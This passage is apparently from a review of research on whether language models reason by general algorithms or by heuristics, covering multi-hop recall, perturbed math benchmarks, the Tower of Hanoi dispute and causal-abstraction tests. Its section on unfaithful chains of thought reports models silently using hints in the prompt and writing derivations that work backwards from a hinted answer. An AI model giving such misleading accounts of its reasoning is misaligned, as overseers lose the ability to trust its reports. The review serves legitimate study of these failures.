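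All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without doing so they did no better than chance on the test couples. To find out whether the models had stored the facts in the wrong order across their layers, the researchers trained earlier layers on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces. This didn't help. If order had been the only problem, the models should have got about half of the questions right even without this change, since the facts would be in the right order about half the time by luck.

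The models did succeed when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. No training text linked Kevin to Python's creator, so this is better evidence of latent two-step reasoning than a correct answer about "Imagine".

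In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest why real facts might be easier to use. They trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts, only some of which also appeared in two-step training questions. The model eventually answered new two-step questions correctly if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only alone, accuracy stayed near chance.

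In both cases, the lower layers formed the bridge. To test whether the model used the bridge when it answered correctly, the researchers replaced the bridge's vector with one for the same entity from a different question. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy. When the second fact had appeared only on its own in training, the upper layers had never learned to look it up from an internal bridge, because the lower layers had already found the answers to single facts and the upper layers only had to convert them into output. When the researchers made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, the model could combine all the types of fact.

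A real fact, such as who created Python, has probably appeared in many contexts where a model had to combine it with other information, whereas Hay's birthplace appeared only in the fine-tuning data. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) partly supports this explanation. It reports that a small change to the training data overcomes a similar failure in synthetic tasks, and that ordinary pretraining seems to have a comparable effect.

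### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models can follow several steps without writing them down, at least when they don't have to recall the facts. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that leading models reliably track data through five or six steps of a lookup task without a chain of thought. But Khandelwal and Pavlick found that modern models still sometimes fail to combine two facts even when they can handle each step separately.

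Models don't acquire this ability easily in training. A 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that introduced the iGSM word problems, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters that had trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing would score 33%. The largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of that margin over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Because the prompt supplies every fact, missing knowledge can't explain the failure. The leading models in *Think Fast* can evidently do such steps, but a lookup task doesn't test whether they can also recall a year from memory and use it as the middle step.

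## Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason

Most of the language models discussed so far learned mainly by predicting text, and they wrote out their steps in response to an instruction or a worked example in the prompt. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to do this. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual stages. The model first learns to imitate detailed solutions written by people. It then writes its own solutions, and the developers reward the better ones. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so no person has to judge the solution.

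Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to 7 × 49, and 10 of them reach the correct answer, 343. In simplified terms, training makes those 10 solutions more likely and the other 6 less likely. If solutions with the carry written out succeed more often than quick guesses, the model will gradually write out more carries. It will also check its work more often if checking catches mistakes. This kind of training could therefore weaken shortcuts.

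Reinforcement learning could also reward shortcuts. A program that checks only the final answer, such as 343, gives the same reward for long multiplication, a product recalled from memory, and a solution with two mistakes that cancel out. If a shortcut works on every training problem, the reward never penalizes it. Kempt and Lavie mention that a checker can also score intermediate steps, which would help where a program can verify them.

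Reinforcement learning may also add less than the scores suggest. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Both versions could write the same total amount of text, and a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. The ordinary versions did about as well as the reasoning versions on MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. The reasoning versions did better on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition exam, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam.

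The newer problems may have needed more reasoning, or the older ones may have been more contaminated. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam while the models did worse, which suggests contamination. So on familiar problems, the training may mainly help a model find on its first attempt an answer that it would otherwise find after several.

### Ciphers and other rare tasks

GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers only at the few shifts that are common on the web, and it tended to replace unlikely words with likely ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests and several others on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

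The first weakness had largely disappeared in o1-preview. When the message was probable text, the model was about as accurate with a shift of 12 as with the common shift of 13, whereas GPT-4 almost never got a shift of 12 right. It also formed acronyms correctly from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the first letter. Stored tables for a few common ciphers can't explain the result at 12, so the model must have had either a general way of shifting letters or tables for many more shifts.

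The bias towards likely text remained. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. As with GPT-4, a slight bias on each letter is enough to explain the gap.

Some of the difference between common and rare versions also returned when the tasks were harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1-preview was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. With less probable messages, it did better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12.

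OpenAI showed users how long o1's chain of thought was but not what it contained. The model used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. It may have a quick method for the common version and work through the rare one step by step, but extra checking on the rare version would also use more tokens. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for likely text could arise because the model still generates each written step as probable text, and perhaps also because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to a plausible answer.

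### Familiar problems that need a new method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the method has to change, whereas a cipher with a different shift needs the same method. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of American competition problems, with as few edits as possible. One version has a simple change, which alters the answer but not the method, and the other has a hard change, which makes the original method fail.

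In one problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the seats are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The seats must still be consecutive, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

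These are the scores of five of the 18 models, in per cent. The first three are reasoning models, and none of the models could run code.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

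All 18 models did worse on the hard changes, but most people would too, because the new problems require harder mathematics. The wrong answers are better evidence of memorization than the drop in scores. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's mistakes on problems where it had solved an easier version, and attributed 40% of them to memorization. With so few cases, the true share could be about 20% to 60%. If it is 40%, memorization accounts for roughly half of o1-mini's 16-point drop.

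One original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest integer. In a quarter of its attempts at the hard version, o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both as the answer, as the original problem required. It made no other kind of mistake. Since it had solved the new equation, the difficulty of the mathematics can't explain the error.

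For the three models with the highest scores on the original problems, at least a tenth of the wrong answers to problems with hard changes matched the original answer. That may be only because stronger models make fewer mistakes of other kinds. But putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt also misled the models on some problems with hard changes, though it helped on others. For most models, the net improvement was less than 5%.

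Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found a much larger drop on far easier problems. They collected 158 puzzles and school problems in Chinese and changed a condition in each so that it needed a completely different solution. In one problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 ≈ 2.3 hours. In the changed version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

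The best model on the changed problems was o1, which fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. Comparing models with their reasoning counterparts shows what long chains of thought added:

| Models | Original, ordinary | Original, reasoning | Changed, ordinary | Changed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 80.0 | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7 | 81.9 | 21.4 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 71.9 | 86.5 | 18.7 | 22.7 |

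Reasoning helped with the familiar problems but made little difference to the changed ones, as one would expect if the models mostly became better at carrying out the usual solution.

A model might also mistake the change for a typo and solve the problem the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues therefore added a note that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. With the note, o1's score rose to 41.0%, so it could handle some of the changes when warned. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 26.3%.

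Unanswerable questions explain only part of the failure. DeepSeek-R1 recognized fewer than 10% of them, but only 32 of the 158 changed problems have no solution, so a model that failed all 32 could still have scored 80%. The researchers also selected original problems that leading models could solve, which makes the drop in scores look larger. That selection doesn't explain why o1 failed 70% of the changed problems, most of which are at elementary-school level.

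The reasoning models probably did better in *MATH-Perturb* because a wrong method often breaks down on a competition problem, and a long chain of thought gives the model a chance to notice. The usual calculation for the two cars, however, can be completed without difficulty even when they drive apart. Similarly, o4-mini usually did the arithmetic in grade-school problems with impossible premises. The arithmetic can be correct in both cases, so a model will catch the error only if it checks whether the calculation fits the question.

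### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to avoid contaminated exam problems, so they turned to four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi**: move a stack of $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- **Checker Jumping**: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
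- **River Crossing**: take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's models and o3-mini, taking 25 samples at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. The reasoning models did well on medium-sized puzzles, where their ordinary counterparts struggled, but both kinds scored almost zero on large ones. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left.

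The researchers conclude that the models lack a general ability to solve such problems. But a solver that follows the right procedure with occasional errors would also usually fail on larger puzzles, as with long multiplication, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time but the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) only 8% of the time.

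Other results are harder to explain by a fixed error rate. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. It was nearly perfect with five disks, yet it failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, which would make this failure another effect of familiarity. Putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt did not help. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the algorithm, which they may already have known.

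Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, argues that the models were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model listed some moves, wrote that the pattern continued, and stopped to avoid making the answer too long. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks would take some 82,000 tokens, which is over the token limit. Eight disks would take only about 2,600, so the limit doesn't explain failures there. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stop earlier than they need to.

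Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models therefore encode the algorithm in some form, although they could have recalled the program, which is a standard textbook example. The experiment doesn't show that a model could carry out the procedure itself, because a computer makes the moves when the program runs.

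The most damaging objection concerns River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people, and the original study counted every attempt at these sizes as a failure. This invalidates the results for the larger puzzles but doesn't explain the failure with three pairs, where a solution exists.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length was not the only problem. But it had to get all 255 moves right, and errors could add up across requests. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth.

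On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably took 100 actor-agent pairs across in a boat for four. This takes 197 crossings but hardly any search, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back each time, which keeps every actor with their own agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

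The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires, and a collapse in accuracy on long puzzles could come from either a shortcut or a general procedure with occasional errors. Starting the Tower of Hanoi from an unusual arrangement of disks would be more informative, because the rules would be the same but the familiar list of moves would no longer work.

### Written steps that do not support the answer

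Readers can learn which method a model used from its chain of thought only if the chain of thought is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a way to find illogical leaps in solutions that reach the right answer. The researchers discard solutions with wrong answers because these may contain ordinary mistakes. They identify the steps that the written argument depends on, and automated raters answer yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers themselves then read the suspicious solutions. They applied this procedure to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, to DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and to two Qwen models.

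Barez and colleagues summarize the study's findings on problems from the Putnam exam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. The models occasionally made a nonsensical simplification without acknowledging it and still gave the right answer. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct value of 13.

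The written steps in these solutions don't fully account for the answers. The model may have remembered the answer to a public problem, used a heuristic, or worked out the missing step inside the network, but the solutions alone don't show how it reached the answer. Small models trained without reinforcement learning, only on valid solutions to generated word problems, also reached right answers through invalid steps.

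Hints in the prompt allow a more controlled test, because the experimenter knows what the shortcut is. In work reviewed by Barez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt and checked whether the model mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Rewarding only the final answer gives a model no incentive to mention the hint. Other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

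In another case, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. The researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. Such a trace is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a gap in the written argument, but it requires access to the network.

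### Small models and training against shortcuts

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues more generally that a chain of thought approximates the solutions a model saw in training, and calls it a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. The researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial environment, then changed the task, the length of the problems or their format.

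These results come from small models trained on artificial tasks and may not carry over to commercial reasoning models. A model trained on only one format might fail on an unfamiliar one, whereas a large model has been trained on thousands. The results are good evidence that training on written steps doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general procedure, but much weaker evidence that large models never learn one.

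In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different kind of training could discourage the shortcuts that ordinary training may encourage. They used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, on a small transformer with 3.2 million parameters. In one of their three artificial tasks, the network has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the answer is instead determined by a shortcut, whether the first number is at least 5.

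Their method compares the weight change each training example would cause with the change that would improve the network's answers on a separate set of problems. It treats an example as suspicious if the two changes point in different directions, or if the example's effect comes mostly from the final answer rather than the intermediate steps. It then gives these examples less weight and removes part of their effect. On sums where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, this raised accuracy from 3.2% to 95.8%.

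The separate set contains only problems that follow the true rule, so the method depends on having examples free of the shortcut. These may be hard to find for a large model whose shortcuts nobody has identified. The reported results also differ between experiments that apparently used the same settings. Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy on problems where the shortcut fails is 87.9% in the main comparison but 74.2% in the search for the best settings.

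Developers could apply a simpler version of the idea to reinforcement learning by including many problems on which the usual solution fails, such as the one about two cars driving apart. Reciting the familiar calculation would earn no reward on these problems. But this training might also teach the model a new surface cue, for example that an unusual word in a familiar problem means there is no answer.

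### Altered olympiad problems in 2026

Newer systems have replaced the reasoning models in all of these experiments, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. A model can't have memorized the answers to unpublished problems, and a high score on such problems across many topics would make it unlikely that the model relies on a small stock of templates. But the model could still use surface cues to choose among a very large number of known techniques, which would fail when a problem seemed to call for one technique but needed another.

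As with multiplication, it also matters whether the model could run code. Huang and colleagues did not allow code execution because a program can solve many of their problems simply by trying every possibility.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, announced a competition about how models solve problems. They are assembling 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them unpublished, and writing templates that generate altered versions, like those for GSM-Symbolic. Competitors receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve the altered versions. They can use both the model's behaviour and its internal activity.

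In the organizers' examples from newer models, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on a geometry problem after it was reworded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% on another problem after typos were added. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10% on a problem that had been changed to make it unanswerable.

These cases were selected to show that the alterations can mislead strong models, so they don't indicate how often this happens. The scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts each. If so, a fall from six right answers to three could easily be chance, and a fall from ten to six is borderline. The drop on the unanswerable problem is too large to be chance and resembles the failures of older models on impossible premises.

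Štefánik and colleagues also tried two simple prediction methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe of the model's internal vectors was correct at most 58% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used signals of the model's confidence during its chain of thought reached 69%. The organizers plan to publish the competition's final results in December 2026.

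## How to tell a set of heuristics from an algorithm

An algorithm gives the right answer for every input in its stated domain, but researchers can rarely test every input. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model could get a million sums right and still be using a procedure that fails on unusual ones. Researchers therefore rely on indirect criteria, some of which need only the model's answers, while others require access to the network's internals.

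### Criteria that need only the answers

One criterion is *extrapolation*. Heuristics learned from examples should work only near those examples, whereas a general procedure should keep working on longer or larger problems. For a learner that only swaps fragments with the same observed effects, coverage defines this boundary exactly. To succeed outside it, a learner needs another mechanism, and Chang and colleagues name two. The learner could use a property of the operation, such as a + b = b + a, or apply the same operation at several steps, as the column method does with digit sums.

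A failure to extrapolate is hard to interpret. An eight-digit pocket calculator adds by an exact method but can't accept a nine-digit number, and a transformer may likewise lack position labels for long inputs. Success can also mislead, because a model that compares two numbers by counting their digits will do well on very long numbers as long as the test rarely includes two of the same length.

A second criterion is *invariance* under irrelevant changes. Højer proposes measuring it by how much the model's probabilities shift:

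$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original problem, $x'$ is the changed one, and $y$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose a model answers a word problem about Tom with 85 (90% probability) or 75 (10%), and the same problem about Anna with 85 (84%) or 75 (16%). The shift is 0.06. If no change of name causes a larger shift, $\varepsilon$ is 0.06 for names.

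A model that answers "yes" to everything would have a perfect $\varepsilon$ of 0. Højer therefore adds another quantity, $\delta$, which measures how far the probability of a valid conclusion falls short of 1. He stresses that such measures would capture only how stable a model is. A bag of heuristics for addition could be perfectly invariant to names, because none of its rules refers to them.

The pattern of errors can be more informative than a score, since different mechanisms often predict different wrong answers. When GPT-4 decoded "otters" as "others", it made the kind of mistake we would expect from a model that prefers likely text. But some errors fit several mechanisms. For example, a model could answer 75 to 47 + 38 because it forgot a carry or because it used a coarse range rule. A strong model may also make too few errors to study.

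### Competence and performance

People who know the column method still make mistakes with it, especially when they are tired or have no paper. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, which is what someone knows how to do, from *performance*, which is what they do on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that researchers who compare people with machines tend to neglect this distinction. A machine may fail because it lacks an ability or because something more superficial prevents it from showing the ability, so a fair comparison has to place similar constraints on people and machines.

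One way to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is only kept from showing it is to remove the suspected constraint and see whether the errors disappear. GPT-4 did much better on base-nine sums when the prompt included worked examples, so its first score understated what it could do. Without a test like this, any failure can be blamed on a constraint. The help must also leave the relevant work to the model. Running a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi doesn't meet this condition, because the program works out the moves.

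If a model is running an algorithm and sometimes slips, its errors should also have a recognizable pattern. GPT-4, when it answered directly, could decode ciphers with a shift of 3 but not 2. Occasional mistakes in counting along the alphabet can't explain that difference.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection to drawing conclusions from the errors of *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions or answer correctly. A wrong answer can be a good continuation of a text. For example, a textbook might print a question with a wrong answer to explain a common mistake, and Chan and colleagues found such passages in a public collection of training text. They compare the problem to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can identify a patient's gender. Any success would be incidental, and the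 errors would reveal little about classifiers trained to identify gender.

A model can also give the right answer without doing the reasoning the problem calls for. Chan and colleagues describe a circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" by suppressing the repeated name and producing the other one. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, because C is the only letter that has appeared once.

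This objection matters because much of the research on neurons and circuits uses base models, including Pythia and GPT-J. It is stronger for logic puzzles than for arithmetic. Text rarely continues "226 − 68 =" with a deliberate mistake, and Llama3-8B gets nearly all such subtractions right. Its arithmetic circuits may well survive later training, but researchers would have to check this in the model after that training.

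### Swapping an intermediate value

An algorithm with several steps computes intermediate values, and a network that implements it should use something that corresponds to each of them. *Causal abstraction* turns this idea into a test, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Take an algorithm that works out (2 + 3) + 4 by first adding 2 and 3 to get 5, then adding 4 to get 9. To find out whether a network does the same, an experimenter can carry out an *interchange intervention*:

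1. Run the network on (5 + 1) + 7 and save the activity of the neurons suspected of holding the first sum, which is 6 here.
2. Run it on (2 + 3) + 4, but overwrite those neurons with the saved activity.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. With 6 in place of 5, it gives 6 + 4 = 10.

If the network also changes its answer from 9 to 10, the neurons behave like the intermediate sum. An answer of 12 would suggest that the neurons hold only the first number, since 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. An answer of 13 would suggest that they already hold the final result of the other problem. If the answer stays at 9, either the neurons don't matter or other parts of the network hold the same information.

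This is activation patching with an exact prediction for each patch. The experimenter repeats it with many pairs of inputs and calculates the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's}}{\text{all interventions tested}}$$

According to the Stanford AI Lab, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network in this way.

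Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be low even when a network's ordinary accuracy is high. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a BERT model trained on extra examples was excellent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but had a very low IIA for an intermediate step in a proposed algorithm. This is evidence that the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm where the researchers looked for it. The model could still be using a different algorithm, or the same one elsewhere.

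### When almost any algorithm fits

A network rarely stores an intermediate value in dedicated neurons, so researchers often train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables. They replace one of these variables with its value from another input, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. They train the map so that the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for as many of these swaps as possible.

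Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Their proof assumes that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps, that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for any given answer, some pattern of activity in each layer can produce it. Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map that gives it a perfect IIA. In the example of (2 + 3) + 4, the map could read all three numbers from the layer, do the addition itself, and choose a pattern of activity that makes the network answer 10, even if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

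The researchers also trained such maps on tasks such as completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a powerful non-linear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, under a suitable description, any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. The usual reply is that the computation is in the description rather than the object. An unrestricted alignment map has the same problem, because the computation can be in the map rather than the language model.

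Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but false matches remain possible. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a made-up rule by which "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent English model follows this rule. But a model may have one direction in its vectors that distinguishes men from women and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A map can choose a direction at 45° to both. Swapping the activity along that direction between the two sentences then changes the verb, as if the model computed number from gender. The researchers found false features of this kind in pretrained models, including in two-digit addition. A high IIA is therefore necessary for a claim about an intermediate value, but not sufficient.

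Several explanations can also fit the same network, even when researchers check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate values.

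The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They used both of the usual approaches:

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.
- Starting from algorithms, they tested two formulas and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect IIA. Both formulas had perfect matches.

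The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate.

These counts exaggerate the problem for arithmetic. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two places as two incompatible explanations, but the difference hardly matters to someone asking whether a network uses heuristics. Exclusive-or also has only four inputs (apart from noise), so there is little for an explanation to predict, whereas an explanation of three-digit addition has to predict the effect of interventions on hundreds of thousands of sums. The researchers fairly reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

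### Restrictions that make the test meaningful

Researchers can make these tests more meaningful by deciding in advance what kind of map to allow. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested, a linear map came close to a perfect IIA only after full training, when the model could do the task. A complex map came close at every stage of training. But a linear map is reasonable only if the model encodes the relevant information linearly. The researchers cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix as part of the evidence that models sometimes don't.

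The map should also work on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so the map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general feature of the network. A different task is an even harder test. Feucht and colleagues used ordinary sums to find circles in Llama, then used those circles to change its answers about months and hours. This would be unlikely to work if the circles had only fitted the original sums.

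Controls can expose a method that succeeds too easily. The experimenter can apply the same method to a network with random weights, or test a false algorithm such as the rule linking gender to verbs. If the IIA is still high, the original result is weak evidence for the proposed algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this sort of control when they fitted a helix to scrambled numbers.

An explanation should also account for the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest using several criteria together and requiring researchers to justify leaving components out. They also consider the more pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for editing a model's answers, but not for deciding between heuristics and an algorithm, because explanations that fit all the sums tested so far may predict different answers to longer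 ones. The most useful interventions are therefore those for which a bag of heuristics and the proposed algorithm would produce different answers.

### Reuse and short descriptions

A general procedure should use the same parts for many inputs. For example, the column method needs only one way of adding 7 and 8, whether they are units or hundreds. To measure reuse, Chang and colleagues take the average similarity of internal vectors that share an intermediate value and subtract the average similarity of those that don't. A large difference means the network represents the value similarly whichever inputs produce it.

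However, Chang and colleagues found this clustering in models that could succeed only by matching patterns, because the researchers had filled the tables at random. Reuse can therefore distinguish an algorithm or good pattern matching from a list of memorized cases, but it can't distinguish an algorithm from good pattern matching. The shared parts could also just be a final stage that converts a result into a token.

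The last criterion is whether someone can describe the network's method much more briefly than by listing cases. It helps to ask how the description grows as the numbers get longer:

- A list of all sums becomes a hundred times as long with every extra digit.
- Range rules that each cover ten possible results become ten times as numerous with every extra digit.
- The column method needs 200 entries for numbers of any length. There are 100 pairs of digits, each with or without an incoming carry.

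By this measure, a small table can be part of an algorithm, as long as the method uses it again in every column.

A description must be both accurate and short, and these aims can conflict. The five cosine terms that describe the modular addition network leave a little of the variation in its logits unexplained. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is a valid interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The length of a description also depends on the available concepts. Without sines and cosines, the modular addition network would look like a large table of numbers.

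### Whether heuristics can amount to reasoning

Some people don't see heuristics and reasoning as alternatives. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a forum post, argues that networks generalize by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training, and that even planning could consist of heuristics. But the post counts any simple Boolean or arithmetic operation as a heuristic, which would make every computer program a bag of heuristics too. If a heuristic is a rule that is right only for some inputs, the claim is more interesting but harder to defend, because a network can also contain exact operations.

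The post proposes a more testable version, that people will be able to understand the decomposition. Its rough guess is that a forward pass might involve a thousand to a million heuristics. It also accepts that several decompositions may be equally good if each is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible. On this view, Méloux and colleagues' many explanations are less of a problem.

Højer argues nearly the opposite, that language models are statistical pattern matchers and not reasoners, because neither their architecture nor their training objective enforces logic. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", which has a clear statistical meaning and fewer psychological associations. His argument is a fair warning against assuming that a model will be consistent. But a network can learn a general method from data even when nothing enforces it, as the modular addition network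 did with trigonometry.

Kempt and Lavie argue that simulated reasoning is a form of reasoning. A reasoning model imitates people when it writes out steps, but it can then test and correct those steps and use them to reach a new conclusion. For this reason, they regard the label "stochastic parrot" for language models as outdated. They don't claim that such models reason as people do, and they attribute the models' brittleness to a lack of common sense and of experience of the world. These gaps may help explain why models calculate a meeting time for two cars that are driving apart.

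Their position treats the model and its written text as one system. A model that adds by writing down every carry could follow an algorithm even if it produces each step with a bag of heuristics. This requires the written steps to determine the answer, so cases in which a model reaches the right answer through an invalid solution count against this view. Højer could accept this and still object that nothing guarantees the next step. The two positions therefore disagree mainly about whether reasoning requires such a guarantee, and less about what models do.

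### The criteria applied to three cases

The table applies the criteria to the transformer that learned addition modulo 113, addition in Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, and small transformers trained on parity, which may count the ones in their input. "Unknown" means the main studies of that case don't report a suitable test.

| Criterion | Modular addition network | Llama addition | Parity by counting |
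|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Right on nearly all sums left out of training; no larger numbers exist in this task | Unknown; most small sums are probably in the training text | Fails on longer sequences and unusual proportions of ones |
| Invariance | Unknown | Partial; some sums are right in one format and wrong in another | Unknown; the order of the bits should not matter |
| Pattern of errors | Unknown; very few errors remain | Unclear; editing neurons fixed 213 of 388 wrong last digits, which fits several accounts | Errors concentrate on counts that were rare in training, as an incomplete table predicts |
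| Intermediate values used | Yes; removing the five frequencies reduces accuracy to chance | Yes for some, such as the 14 in questions about months | Unknown |
| Reuse of parts | Yes; the same five circles serve every sum | Yes; many of the same neurons serve sums, code and word problems | Unknown |
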